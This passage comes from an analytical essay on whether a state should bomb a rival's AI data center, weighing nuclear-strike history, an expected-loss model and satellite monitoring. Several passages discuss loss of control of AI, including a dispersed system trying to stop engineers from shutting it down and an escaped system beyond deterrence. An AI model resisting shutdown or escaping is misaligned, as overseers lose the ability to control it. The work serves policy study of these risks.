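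The pace of software progress matters at least as much. The cap of about three years depends on AI systems speeding up AI research so much that efficiency gains soon make up for the missing chips. The delay would last longer if progress stays closer to its present pace, or if new methods prove hard to find without very large experiments, and it would be shorter if software improves even faster. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better algorithms, better chips and methods for spreading training over many sites will eventually make large data centers unnecessary for pushing AI beyond today's frontier. After that, destroying them would do little to stop AI progress.

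A rough check comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which estimates that a tenfold lead in compute is worth about one to two years of progress. By this rule, a country that lost 90 percent of its chips in an attack and did not rebuild would fall one to two years behind, which is at the lower end of the model's range. Both estimates extrapolate from the same short history of AI, so their agreement is only mildly reassuring.

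The model also concerns the United States and China, and Belmark may resemble neither. If most of its chips are in the building that Arland is watching, and nobody will sell it more, one attack could set it back many years. Russia is in a similar position, since its AI industry would have struggled to replace the Yandex machines. But a country that cannot replace its chips is also less likely to be close to superintelligence. The Council on Foreign Relations cites an estimate from a Kremlin-aligned university that Russia is three to five years behind the leaders. A strike would probably cause the least delay to a leading project, even though that is where it is easiest to justify.

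A peaceful halt could in principle delay dangerous AI far longer than an attack. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips might delay it by decades, even without limits on existing chips or on research into algorithms, because the hardware needed for dangerous AI may not exist yet. The attack on chip production relies on the same reasoning, but a moratorium's effect should not fade the way an attack's does as the defender rebuilds. A moratorium needs the consent of the states that make the chips, however, and Arland cannot obtain that within weeks.

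### The timing dilemma

An attack causes the longest delay if it comes early, when there are fewer sites to hit and the loss of chip production holds back nearly everything the country was going to build. But the evidence of danger is also weakest then, because nobody has yet built a system that does anything alarming and forecasters disagree widely about when anyone will. Two years ago, Arland's satellites would have shown a building site and some cooling equipment, which would not have persuaded any cabinet to go to war.

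Evidence that AI is dangerous gets stronger as an attack becomes less effective. By the time models show abilities that would alarm a government, most of the chips for the next step are already running, so attacking chip production would achieve little in time. The attacker would have to destroy the data centers, and the researcher expects a serious attempt against the United States or China to involve several dozen sites. That would mean a major war with a nuclear power for a delay of three years at most.

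This makes the case for a strike weaker than it looks when a minister considers each premise separately. The government is most likely to recognise the danger in time if it decides late, but a strike is most likely to buy enough time if it comes early, so the argument cannot assume both good evidence and a long delay. If the engineer is right that Belmark needs only weeks, any strike by Arland would be late, and it would hit one site instead of dozens. Unless that site holds most of Belmark's chips, the delay would probably be well below the model's three-year cap.

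Better early evidence would ease the dilemma, and so would measures that a government can justify on weak evidence, such as export controls. Like an early attack, these controls reduce the future supply of chips, but they are far easier to reverse. They do not affect chips that Belmark already has.

The value of a delay depends on how the time is used. If Arland fears domination and is a year or two behind Belmark, a two-year delay might be enough for it to catch up. If it fears that humans will lose control of AI, the delay helps only if people use it to make AI safe, which Yudkowsky thinks could easily take thirty years. Other countries would also keep working while Belmark rebuilt, so the strike might not delay AI development worldwide.

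An attack can make the time it gains less useful. The researcher expects the victim to move its project into protected sites under military control and to prioritize AI that could defeat the next attack. Belmark's worried engineers might then find it much harder to slow the work or to speak to anyone abroad. This political prediction does not come from the calculation, but it is plausible, and it most weakens the case for attacking when a minister wants the extra time for safety research. A minister who believed that Belmark's system would otherwise kill everyone next month would reasonably still choose to gain a year under these worse conditions.

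### What the bombs leave behind

A strike cannot destroy copies of the weights kept elsewhere, or copies of the proprietary software and training data that Brookings says an advanced AI data center contains. The attacks on Amazon and Yandex showed how well data survives when its owner keeps copies at several sites. Even a very large model's weights take up far less storage than a national cloud service's data, so Belmark could copy them more easily than Yandex copied its users' files.

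The same applies in the middle of training. Developers save the partly trained weights at intervals so that a fault does not force them to start again. If Belmark stores the latest copy in another city, it loses the chips in an attack and the few hours or days of work since the last save. Arland would gain the time Belmark needed to find new chips, which might be weeks if Belmark could take over a commercial data center and years if it had none.

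Bombing a data center also cannot undo research. The methods used to build the system are in published papers, the company's files and the memories of its staff, who could apply them to a second project without repeating the failures of the first. Some of those methods may also reduce the compute that the next attempt needs. A strike that killed many of the researchers would be terrible, and although it would remove some of this knowledge, Belmark could train others from the papers and files.

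### Dispersal and hardening

Owners respond to attacks by changing what they build. The Emirates had planned a 5-gigawatt AI campus covering ten square miles in Abu Dhabi, one of the largest such projects outside the United States. After the Iranian attacks, officials began planning a network of data centers across the country and considered adding air defences and putting some sites underground, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. The company in charge says work is going ahead as planned. Ukraine is moving some of its digital infrastructure underground. Russia has ordered commercial data centers to keep 10 percent of their capacity in reserve for essential services, and some Russian companies are looking for space in Kazakhstan. If Belmark also moved its computing abroad, Arland would have to bomb a country with no part in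 the dispute to destroy it.

Brookings warns that reinforced buildings, underground sites and air defences are expensive and may still fail against a long campaign of cheap drones or the loss of the power supply. But even imperfect protection can change the choice Arland faces. Every additional site means more strikes and more deaths for the same delay, and a site that Arland does not know about may escape attack.

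Hardening data centers also hinders the restrained sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues hope for. They want states to agree not to fortify their data centers, but the wars of 2026 have given governments a strong reason to fortify them. *Against racing to AGI* adds that if AI projects became resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, missiles would be the only remaining threat, and a state that wanted to maintain deterrence would have to risk nuclear escalation to carry out that threat.

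Dispersal also makes it harder for Belmark to shut the system down if its own engineers lose control of it. At one large site, they could cut the power in one place. With the system running at ten sites, some of them underground and with independent generators, they would have to shut down all ten, perhaps while the system tried to stop them.

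## When leaders struck nuclear sites and when they negotiated

Nobody has yet bombed a data center to stop a dangerous AI, but governments have faced a similar choice over nuclear sites since 1942. That year, British commandos failed to destroy a Norwegian plant that supplied the German bomb program. Leaders usually had to act on partial intelligence about what a rival was building, as Arland must. In most of these cases, archives, defectors and inspectors have since revealed how accurate the intelligence was.

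### Osirak, 1981

In 1975 France agreed to supply Iraq with Osirak, a 70-megawatt research reactor. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, said publicly that the purchase was the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon. According to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Israel first tried sabotage, setting off explosions at a French factory in April 1979 that damaged the reactor cores before delivery. Its agents may also have murdered three engineers who worked for Iraq. On 7 June 1981, before the reactor had started up, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed it in less than two minutes. Ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian died, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* notes that Israel justified the timing by arguing that bombing a running reactor could cause a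 meltdown.

Governments disagreed widely about how much plutonium Iraq's Osirak reactor could make in a year. Reiter lists estimates of about 8 kilograms from Israel, 4 from France, 2 from Iraq and 1 from the CIA. Even the most sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms, which Iraq could have made in less than eight months by Israel's estimate and in five years by the CIA's.

Iraq would also have had to make the plutonium in secret, which Reiter thinks it could not have done. French technicians worked at the site every day, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, visited every two to four weeks. Diverting enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods and used up extra fuel that France could refuse to supply. Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, and other critics replied that Iraq could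 invent reasons to keep inspectors out, as it did for a few months in 1980. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed on then and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has used new Iraqi sources to reconstruct what the raid interrupted. In her International Security policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, she explains that Iraq meant to use Osirak to gain know-how for a later, better-suited reactor, and did not plan to make its plutonium there. She described the Iraqi effort before the raid as "both directionless and disorganized", as quoted by USC Dornsife. Her *Revisiting Osirak* finds that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also triggered a secret weapons program where none had existed, and that ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of a bomb.

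In Reiter's account of that program, Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist he had imprisoned, and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. The staff grew from 400 scientists to 7,000, and the budget from $400 million to $10 billion. The KGB taught the Iraqis how to disguise and disperse their plants. Iraq also stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so that inspectors could confirm Osirak's destruction while the real work continued elsewhere. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge for enriching uranium and plans for 1,000, and Jafar expected enough material for a first bomb by 1993 or 1994.

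Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq still had no bomb when it fought the United States over Kuwait in 1991. Jeremy Tamsett, whose case Reiter sets out and disputes, argues that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, and that Iraq could not solve the resulting problems in time. Kenneth Pollack, a former US National Security Council official, adds that even a modest delay was enough, because inspections and sanctions ended the program after Iraq's defeat.

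Iraqi records also weaken the idea that Israel created Saddam's nuclear ambition. *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb?* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2011) reports that on 27 March 1979 he told senior officials that Iraq would obtain a nuclear weapon from the Soviet Union to deter Israel from using its arsenal while Iraq fought a long war of attrition. *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (Brands and Palkki, 2011) concludes from such evidence that his aims were mainly offensive.

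Both sides may be right about Saddam, who could have wanted a bomb for years but organised a serious effort only after the raid. The raid did not necessarily cause the growth in staff and money, since Iraq was also fighting Iran for most of the decade. But Reiter has a good answer to Tamsett: Iraq would probably have had no weapon by 1991 even if Osirak had survived, because its engineers had not solved several other problems of bomb design. Pollack's argument also depends on Saddam invading Kuwait, which nobody in Israel could have predicted in 1981, so if the raid did save the region from an Iraqi bomb, luck played a large part.

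### Syria, 2007

In 2007 the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. American intelligence agencies were confident that the building was a reactor but much less confident that Syria had a weapons program, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. Bush, who had invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that did not exist, refused. In his memoir, which Fuhrmann quotes, he says that the air force could easily have destroyed the site but that bombing a sovereign country without warning "would create severe blowback".

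In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building, and did not admit doing so for more than ten years. Syria denied that it had been building a reactor and bulldozed the ruins, and few leaders condemned the attack. Israel's silence probably helped, because it let the Syrian government avoid retaliating without losing face. As far as anyone knows, Syria never rebuilt the reactor. In 2014 the Islamic State captured the surrounding region, and could have seized the reactor if it had still been there.

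This is the best case for a preventive strike. But Syria had one unfinished building, depended on foreigners to build it, and preferred to hide the loss. In her policy brief, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of a strike depends on how advanced the target's program is. A state with little nuclear infrastructure may decide it is not worth starting again. One that is partway to making its own fuel may give up or become more determined. One that has already mastered the process can rebuild quickly and has a new reason to finish. She presents this as a plausible hypothesis, and there are too few cases to test it properly. If the same pattern holds for AI, Belmark is close to the most advanced stage, since it has trained staff, a working site and a nearly finished system.

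### Cuba, 1962

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the most famous case of a leader who had an air strike ready and chose something slower. It differs from the attempts to prevent a first bomb, because the Soviet Union already had a large nuclear arsenal when it began moving missiles to Cuba. President Kennedy learned of the missile sites on 16 October, and like Arland he had little time, because the missiles would soon be ready to fire. Several advisers wanted to bomb the sites, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff urged him to bomb them and then invade. However, the air force could not promise to destroy every missile.

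On 22 October Kennedy announced a naval blockade, which stopped further deliveries and gave both governments time, while the threat of an air strike remained. On 27 October his brother Robert met the Soviet ambassador and privately assured him that American missiles would leave Turkey within a few months. Kennedy also offered to promise publicly not to invade Cuba. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would withdraw his missiles.

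Washington had no confirmation that nuclear warheads had reached Cuba, and it did not know that they included nearly a hundred for short-range weapons that could destroy an invasion force. The island also held several times as many Soviet troops as the Americans had estimated. American officials learned about the short-range warheads only some thirty years later, from former Soviet officers. Moscow had told its commander not to use the warheads without permission, but on 27 October a Soviet crew shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's approval. Bombing and then invading Cuba might therefore have started a nuclear war that Kennedy's advisers did not know they were risking.

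The blockade was dangerous too. American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Kennedy's choice was probably the better one, though we can't tell how risky it was from a single good outcome. The crisis does show that talks can succeed within days if the leaders have a private channel and something to trade. Arland might have time for such talks even if the engineer is right about the deadline.

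### China, 1964

Kennedy also considered attacking China's nuclear program before its first test. Fuhrmann reports that the options included tactical nuclear weapons and teams of Taiwanese saboteurs. Using declassified documents, the historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson report that American officials sounded out Moscow about joint action and found no interest. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and on 16 October China tested its first bomb.

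American analysts had expected China's first nuclear bomb to use plutonium, but debris from the test showed that it used enriched uranium. They had also misidentified a plant at Baotou as a plutonium reactor. Attacking that plant would have killed people and risked a war without affecting the enriched uranium for the first bomb.

Kennedy feared that a nuclear China would behave far more aggressively, but China has never used its nuclear weapons, and an American president visited Beijing eight years after its first nuclear test. The case does not clearly show that leaders exaggerate such threats, however, because China's bomb did not prevent a border conflict with the Soviet Union in 1969, and Fuhrmann notes that Moscow then seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear sites.

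### North Korea, 1994

People who argue against negotiating usually cite North Korea's bomb. When the IAEA detected irregularities at the country's nuclear plants in the early 1990s and sought special inspections, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. William Perry, then US defence secretary, later said that Washington was "prepared to risk a war" to stop the program. The American commander in South Korea warned that an Osirak-style raid would lead North Korea to invade the South. Former president Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang, and in October 1994 the two countries signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its plutonium reactors at Yongbyon under inspection, in return for fuel oil and two reactors less suited to making weapons.

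The deal broke down in 2002, when Washington accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Critics say the agreement bought off a government that was cheating. Braut-Hegghammer disagrees, citing the years from 1994 to 2000 as evidence that engagement contains such states better than isolation does. The plutonium freeze lasted about eight years, longer than any delay historians confidently attribute to a preventive strike, and there was no war. But North Korea kept its reactor and spent fuel, so it could quickly resume making plutonium once the deal ended. Removing the spent fuel would have been better, although Pyongyang might have refused to sign a deal that required it.

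### What the case counts show

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps compiled a dataset of every known occasion from 1941 to 2000 when a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They counted a case as serious consideration if a leader authorised an attack that never happened, a government asked another country to help with an attack, or leaders or cabinet-level officials privately argued for one.

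They found that a state was more likely to attack, or consider attacking, if it had fought the other state before, if the other state was highly autocratic, and if their foreign policies diverged. In one of their statistical models, the coefficient for earlier violent conflict is 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.9 to 4.8. The effect is clearly positive, but its size is uncertain. Researchers who reran the original code on the original data in 2020 got the same figure, which confirms the calculation but does not show that the pattern would hold in new cases.

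Their most worrying finding is that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did little to discourage states. Fuhrmann's case histories seem to conflict with this, since he thinks the likely consequences of war helped dissuade the United States from attacking China and North Korea. Leaders may consider an attack despite fearing the consequences, but that fear often stops them at the last moment. Indira Gandhi, for example, approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s, but India called it off.

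In 2011 Kreps and Fuhrmann studied the effects of 16 attacks on nuclear facilities from 1942 to 2007. They found that the peacetime attacks caused only modest delays. Wartime attacks did worse, because bombs missed or the attackers did not know where the important sites were. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, the United States did not attack some Iraqi facilities because it did not know about them. The attacks that worked came well before the threat was imminent, when international law gives the least support to force. Advocates of attacking AI facilities face much the same timing dilemma.

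These results could mislead because leaders do not choose their targets at random. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counts only two peacetime strikes between 1941 and 2012, Osirak and al-Kibar, and both hit a program concentrated in one place. Leaders usually held back when the target was dispersed or could hit back hard, so the record omits the strikes that would probably have gone worst. Arland's rival could do it great harm, so the two successes are weak evidence about Arland's chances.

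The bias can also make strikes look worse than they are. Attackers tend to pick the programs that frighten them most, and a very determined government may press on whether or not it is attacked. Some of Iraq's later effort may be an example. The record of diplomacy is biased in the same way, since governments often negotiate where force looks too risky. It would therefore be unfair to conclude from North Korea's bomb and Syria's ruined reactor that bombing works better than diplomacy.

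There are also very few cases. Neither peacetime strike led to a war, but if each had carried a 50 percent risk of war, there would still have been a one in four chance of avoiding war both times. Secrecy hides other cases. Horschig's *Turning a Blind Eye*, which introduces a newer dataset of preventive attacks from 1942 to 2023, finds that they have become more frequent and that states have carried out several operations without openly admitting them. States probably also considered some attacks for which no records are public yet.

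### Iran, from a deal to a war

In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps applied their findings to Iran. They thought an attack on its nuclear sites was less likely than news coverage implied, because Iran had never fought a direct war with Israel or the United States. They also doubted that an attack would work, since Iran had spread out its facilities, might have secret ones, and had the experts to rebuild.

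For a time, diplomacy made an attack less pressing. In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and other powers to limit its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. It could enrich uranium only to 3.67 percent, far below the 90 percent that a bomb needs, and it accepted close inspection. Critics objected that important limits would expire after ten or fifteen years and that Iran kept its centrifuges and expertise. President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent.

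On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing the next day, and on 22 June the United States struck three nuclear sites. Israel and Iran had already fired missiles at each other in 2024, which fits the pattern Fuhrmann and Kreps found, in which violence between two states precedes an attack on nuclear sites. Before the war, the IAEA had said it had "no indication" of a systematic Iranian weapons program, according to CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile*. But Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, in theory enough for about ten bombs.

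Trump said that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear program. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in late 2025 that they had delayed Iran considerably, but that a country with enough knowledge can rebuild what it loses. On 28 February 2026, eight months after the first campaign, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. The intense fighting died down in April, but talks on new nuclear limits never began, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

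According to the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, inspectors do not know where Iran's highly enriched uranium is or what condition it is in, and they have also lost track of 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched material. Before June 2025 they had visited Iranian facilities almost daily. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that they visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but no other site, and that the IAEA board referred Iran to the UN Security Council the same month.

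Inspectors have never seen the enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. They planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began first, according to Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*. Diplomats suspect that the plant is in a network of tunnels under the city, but nobody outside Iran has confirmed where it is or whether it holds any uranium. If inspectors had visited a day earlier, they might have settled both questions.

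Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly warns that the missing information is not evidence that Iran has diverted uranium to a bomb. The figure of 440.9 kilograms is an estimate for 13 June 2025, and some of the material may be buried or ruined. The strikes may therefore have caused a long delay, but nobody can measure it, and a government that cannot measure it will be tempted to attack again.

Iran has also become much more suspicious of inspection. Its president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on new procedures in Cairo that September, but Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November, according to the IAEA report text published by the Iranian news site Tabnak. Iran accuses its attackers of using inspectors' legal authority as cover for strikes, and *The Business Times* notes that both campaigns followed IAEA findings.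 This matters to Arland because Belmark will be less willing to admit inspectors if it thinks their report may become the reason for a raid.

The strikes might also deter countries other than Iran. Matthew Kroenig, a national security strategist, argues that leaders elsewhere must now expect a devastating confrontation if they start an illegal weapons program. The Hill's *Trump's bombs won't solve the nuclear proliferation problem* quotes this argument and disputes it. Some leaders may well decide not to try. Others may conclude that they need to build in secret and finish quickly, as Iraq tried to do after 1981. It is too early to tell which reaction will be more common.

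### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI facilities, like nuclear sites, are expensive and depend on supplies that few countries can provide. France could have stopped an Iraqi bomb by withholding reactor fuel, and the states that make advanced chips have similar power over anyone who needs to import them. Both kinds of site also have civilian and military uses, so outsiders can see a building without knowing its purpose.

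The nuclear comparison is weaker for the material itself. The IAEA could estimate Iran's stock of enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram, and a bomb requires a minimum amount. Governments can also count chips, but nobody knows how many a catastrophic AI system would need, and the number falls as software improves, so a limit that seems strict this year might be far too loose in three years. The nearest nuclear parallel to model weights is the enriched uranium that may have survived the bombing of Isfahan. But uranium can't be copied as weights can, and Iran would have to enrich it further and build a weapon around it.

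Inspection would also be harder. IAEA inspectors rely on a treaty, decades of practice and instruments that detect radioactive material. No agency has a comparable right to enter data centers and examine the models inside. An inspector at Belmark's site could count the racks and read the electricity meter, but would learn much less than the French technicians could from Osirak's fuel. The inspector would have to test the system to find out whether it is dangerous, and Belmark would probably regard the model as its most valuable secret. Iraq's secret program also showed that an honest inspection of one site can reassure the world while the important work goes on elsewhere.

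States ran the nuclear programs in all these cases, whereas private companies own many of the largest AI facilities. Belmark's government may believe the company's claim that the site serves ordinary customers. An assurance from Belmark's leaders would then be worth less than one from Khrushchev, who knew what he had sent to Cuba. Private ownership could also help Arland, since a company has investors, insurers and foreign customers who may want the work to stop long before a government would give in.

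Speed may be the biggest difference between the nuclear cases and AI. Iraq had still not built a bomb ten years after Osirak, and the freeze in North Korea lasted about eight years. In that time leaders change and enemies sometimes make peace, and much of the good that came from past delays depended on such events. An attack on a leading AI project might delay it by three years at most, far less time than those events took, and Arland believes it has only weeks to decide.

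Waiting also worked out well in China's case because its leaders wanted their country to survive, so their rivals could deter them even after they got the bomb. This offers some comfort to a minister in Arland who fears domination by Belmark, but not to one who fears losing control of an AI system, since an escaped system may have no country that rivals could threaten.

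## Deciding when the danger is uncertain

Arland's ministers may not find out in time whether the engineer is right, but they can still work out how sure they would have to be for a strike to make sense, and which of their beliefs that depends on. The numbers in this exercise are invented.

Let p be the probability that the danger at Belmark's site is real. If it is real and nobody averts it, the catastrophe does 100 units of harm. A strike averts the catastrophe with probability 0.5. That is a high estimate if Belmark is a leading AI power, because an attack would then probably delay the danger by three years at most. The strike also has a 0.1 probability of starting a war, which does 40 units of harm. Regardless of the outcome, the strike does 1 unit of harm through the people it kills and the damage to Arland's reputation.

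### How sure Arland would have to be

The expected loss from a choice is the sum of the losses from each possible outcome, each multiplied by its probability. If Arland does nothing, its expected loss is 100p. If it strikes, half of the danger remains, which comes to 50p. The risk of war adds 0.1 × 40 = 4 and the strike itself adds 1, so the total is 50p + 5. This is less than 100p when p is above 0.10, so Arland should strike if p is above that level.

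This threshold is low. If Arland struck ten sites that each had an 11 percent chance of being dangerous, about nine of them would be harmless, and the calculation would still justify all ten strikes. Readers who find that hard to accept can look for a mistaken assumption, because modest changes to the assumptions move the threshold a long way.

| Assumption changed | Calculation | Strike only if p is above |
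|---|---|---|
| None | 5 ÷ 50 | 10% |
| The strike averts the catastrophe only one time in five | 5 ÷ 20 | 25% |
| The chance of war is 30 percent | 13 ÷ 50 | 26% |
| The catastrophe costs 1,000 | 5 ÷ 500 | 1% |
| The catastrophe and the war each cost 1,000 | 101 ÷ 500 | 20% |
| One strike in ten on a harmless site leads Belmark to build a dangerous system in secret | 15 ÷ 60 | 25% |

The last row reflects what seems to have happened in Iraq after the raid on Osirak. The rows about harm show why the size of the danger alone does not settle whether to use force. A minister can lower the threshold to 1 percent by assuming a catastrophe ten times worse, but it rises back to 20 percent if the war could be equally terrible.

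A strike should also be compared with talks, since doing nothing is a weak alternative. Suppose that talks with Belmark would avert the danger with probability 0.3 and cause no loss themselves. The expected loss from talking is then 70p, and a strike, at 50p + 5, is better only when p is above 0.25. If talks are as likely to work as a strike, their expected loss is 50p, so talking is better even if the danger is certain.

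Talks might hurt Arland, though, because a demand for inspection gives Belmark a reason to move the weights. If that warning added 3 to Arland's losses, the expected loss from talking would be 70p + 3 and the threshold would fall back to 0.10. So Arland's ministers should put as much effort into judging their chances with Belmark as into judging the engineer.

### One more look

Now suppose that Arland can get one more piece of evidence before it decides, perhaps from a second defector. This evidence will point to danger 90 percent of the time if the danger is real and 10 percent of the time if the site is harmless. Arland starts with p = 0.3, and talks are not an option for now.

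Striking at once is worth 50 × 0.3 − 5 = 10 more than doing nothing. The value of waiting takes four steps.

1. The chance of a true alarm is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the chance of a false one is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. Together they make 0.34.
2. After an alarm, the probability that the danger is real is 0.27 ÷ 0.34, or about 0.79. A strike is then worth 50 × 0.79 − 5, or about 34.7.
3. After an all-clear, the probability is 0.03 ÷ 0.66, or about 0.05. That is below the threshold of 0.10, so Arland does not strike and gains nothing.
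4. Waiting is therefore worth 0.34 × 34.7, or about 11.8.

Waiting for an alarm comes out 1.8 ahead of striking today. A strike today has a 70 percent chance of hitting a harmless site, compared with about 21 percent for a strike after an alarm. But if Arland waits, it will miss one real danger in ten.

This assumes that a strike will still be possible after the look. If there is a chance q that Belmark copies the weights elsewhere in the meantime, so that a later strike achieves nothing, waiting is worth 11.8 × (1 − q). That falls below 10 once q exceeds 1 − 10 ÷ 11.8, or about 15 percent. This threshold is lower when Arland is already more confident that the facility is dangerous, so a shorter delay is enough to make waiting the worse choice.

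| Probability that the danger is real | Value of striking now | Value of waiting for the look | Highest acceptable chance that the window closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 3.6 | Any |
| 20% | 5 | 7.7 | 35% |
| 30% | 10 | 11.8 | 15% |
| 40% | 15 | 15.9 | 6% |
| 50% | 20 | 20 | None |

If the probability of danger is already above 50 percent, the look is useless, because even an all-clear would leave the probability above 10 percent and Arland would strike anyway. An unreliable look is useless for the same reason. At p = 0.3, an all-clear from a source that is right 60 percent of the time would still leave the probability at 22 percent. In that case, a source must be right about four times in five to change the decision, and waiting for a less reliable one only delays an unpleasant choice.

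Waiting becomes much more attractive once talks are an option again. If Arland waits, then strikes after an alarm and talks after an all-clear, waiting is worth 11.8 + 30 × 0.03 = 12.7. If the window for a strike closes, Arland can still talk, which is worth 30 × 0.3 = 9. Waiting then beats an immediate strike unless the chance that the window closes exceeds about 73 percent, compared with 15 percent when talks are left out. The 73 percent figure is too high if Belmark would bargain less once its weights were safe, as it well might. Still, the difference shows how much a cabinet's haste depends on believing that only a strike could work.

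### What a choice is worth if Arland keeps it open

The 1.8 that Arland gains by waiting is an example of option value. Two papers from 1974, one by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and the other by Claude Henry, introduced the idea. Cass Sunstein's *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) explains Arrow and Fisher's example of a redwood forest that the authorities can preserve or open to clear-cut logging. Nobody yet knows how much people will value the forest. The authorities can preserve it now and still log it later, but they cannot get it back once it is logged. Logging is therefore justified only if its expected benefits exceed its costs by enough to make up for the lost choice.

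The option-value argument for delay applies only if there is uncertainty and at least one choice cannot be undone. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis adds that the decision-maker must have an opportunity to learn. If Arland expects no new evidence, delay has no option value, because a later strike would be no better informed.

Arland's strike resembles the logging because nobody can undo the bombing or bring back the staff it kills. But the comparison assumes that the forest will still be there if the authorities wait. If Belmark's weights could leave the building, waiting can also remove an option. Sunstein describes the same difficulty with climate change. The judge Richard Posner argued that cutting emissions early keeps options open, because greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for so long. Others replied that money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered either, so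 the same theory could also justify delay. Sunstein concludes that the answer depends on how likely and how large the losses are on each side.

In Arland's case, q measures how irreversible waiting is. If q is zero, the classic argument for patience holds in full. At 15 percent the two irreversible losses balance, and above that a strike preserves more of what Arland cares about. A minister who says "we can always strike later" and one who says "it is now or never" are making different guesses about q, and it would help if they said so. Arland might also be able to lower q without striking, for instance by offering Belmark something in exchange for keeping the system where it is while the two sides talk.

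### What outsiders can see of an AI project

Arland needs its next look at the site to be informative, but satellites are much better at measuring a site than at showing what it is for. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says its analysts recognise an AI data center by the combination of cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. They count the cooling units and measure the fans to estimate how much power the chips draw, and from that how many chips there are. They also use building permits and company statements where these exist.

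Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies this to a site in Inner Mongolia. It estimates the site's power at 170 megawatts and its compute at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common yardstick. Analysts can sometimes also tell whether a building is in use. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* gives the coloured traces that moving fans leave in a satellite image as one reason to think a building at Horinger was running in August 2026.

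The estimates are rough but useful. Epoch AI says that a power estimate falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 percent of the time. Some errors are larger, as when its analysts mistook the condensers on a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for cooling towers and their model gave 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Some of Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans, yet can hold tens of thousands of chips. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's working AI compute, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. Governments have better satellites, as well as spies and intercepted messages, so they presumably miss less, but there is no public figure for how much.

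What happens inside the site matters more to Arland. AI companies rent compute under secret agreements that often hide who is using a site, and a photograph can't show which algorithms the chips are running, what the resulting model can do or where its copies are. If a site would look the same whether it ran an online shop or trained a dangerous system, a photograph of it is equally likely in both cases, so Arland's probability would still be 0.3 after a thousand of them.

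*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that algorithms, model architectures and more efficient use of data may reveal as much about AI progress as chips and buildings do. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials and developers with a strong model that needed much less infrastructure than its American rivals. Outsiders who judge by buildings could miss a threat that developed this way. They could also raise a false alarm, for instance if China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service and Washington mistook this for a rush to build superintelligence.

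Secrecy makes both errors more likely. *Against racing to AGI* describes a hypothetical government that knows its rival has started hiding its best work, wrongly concludes that a particular data center houses it, and considers firing missiles at the building. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, criticizes deterrence by sabotage for having red lines that are unclear and that nobody can monitor. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* supports satellites as just one of several ways to check an AI agreement. The evidence that could move Arland from 0.3 to 0.8 would have to come from people with access to the system, such as inspectors or another insider, who can lie or be mistaken.

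### Iraq, 2003

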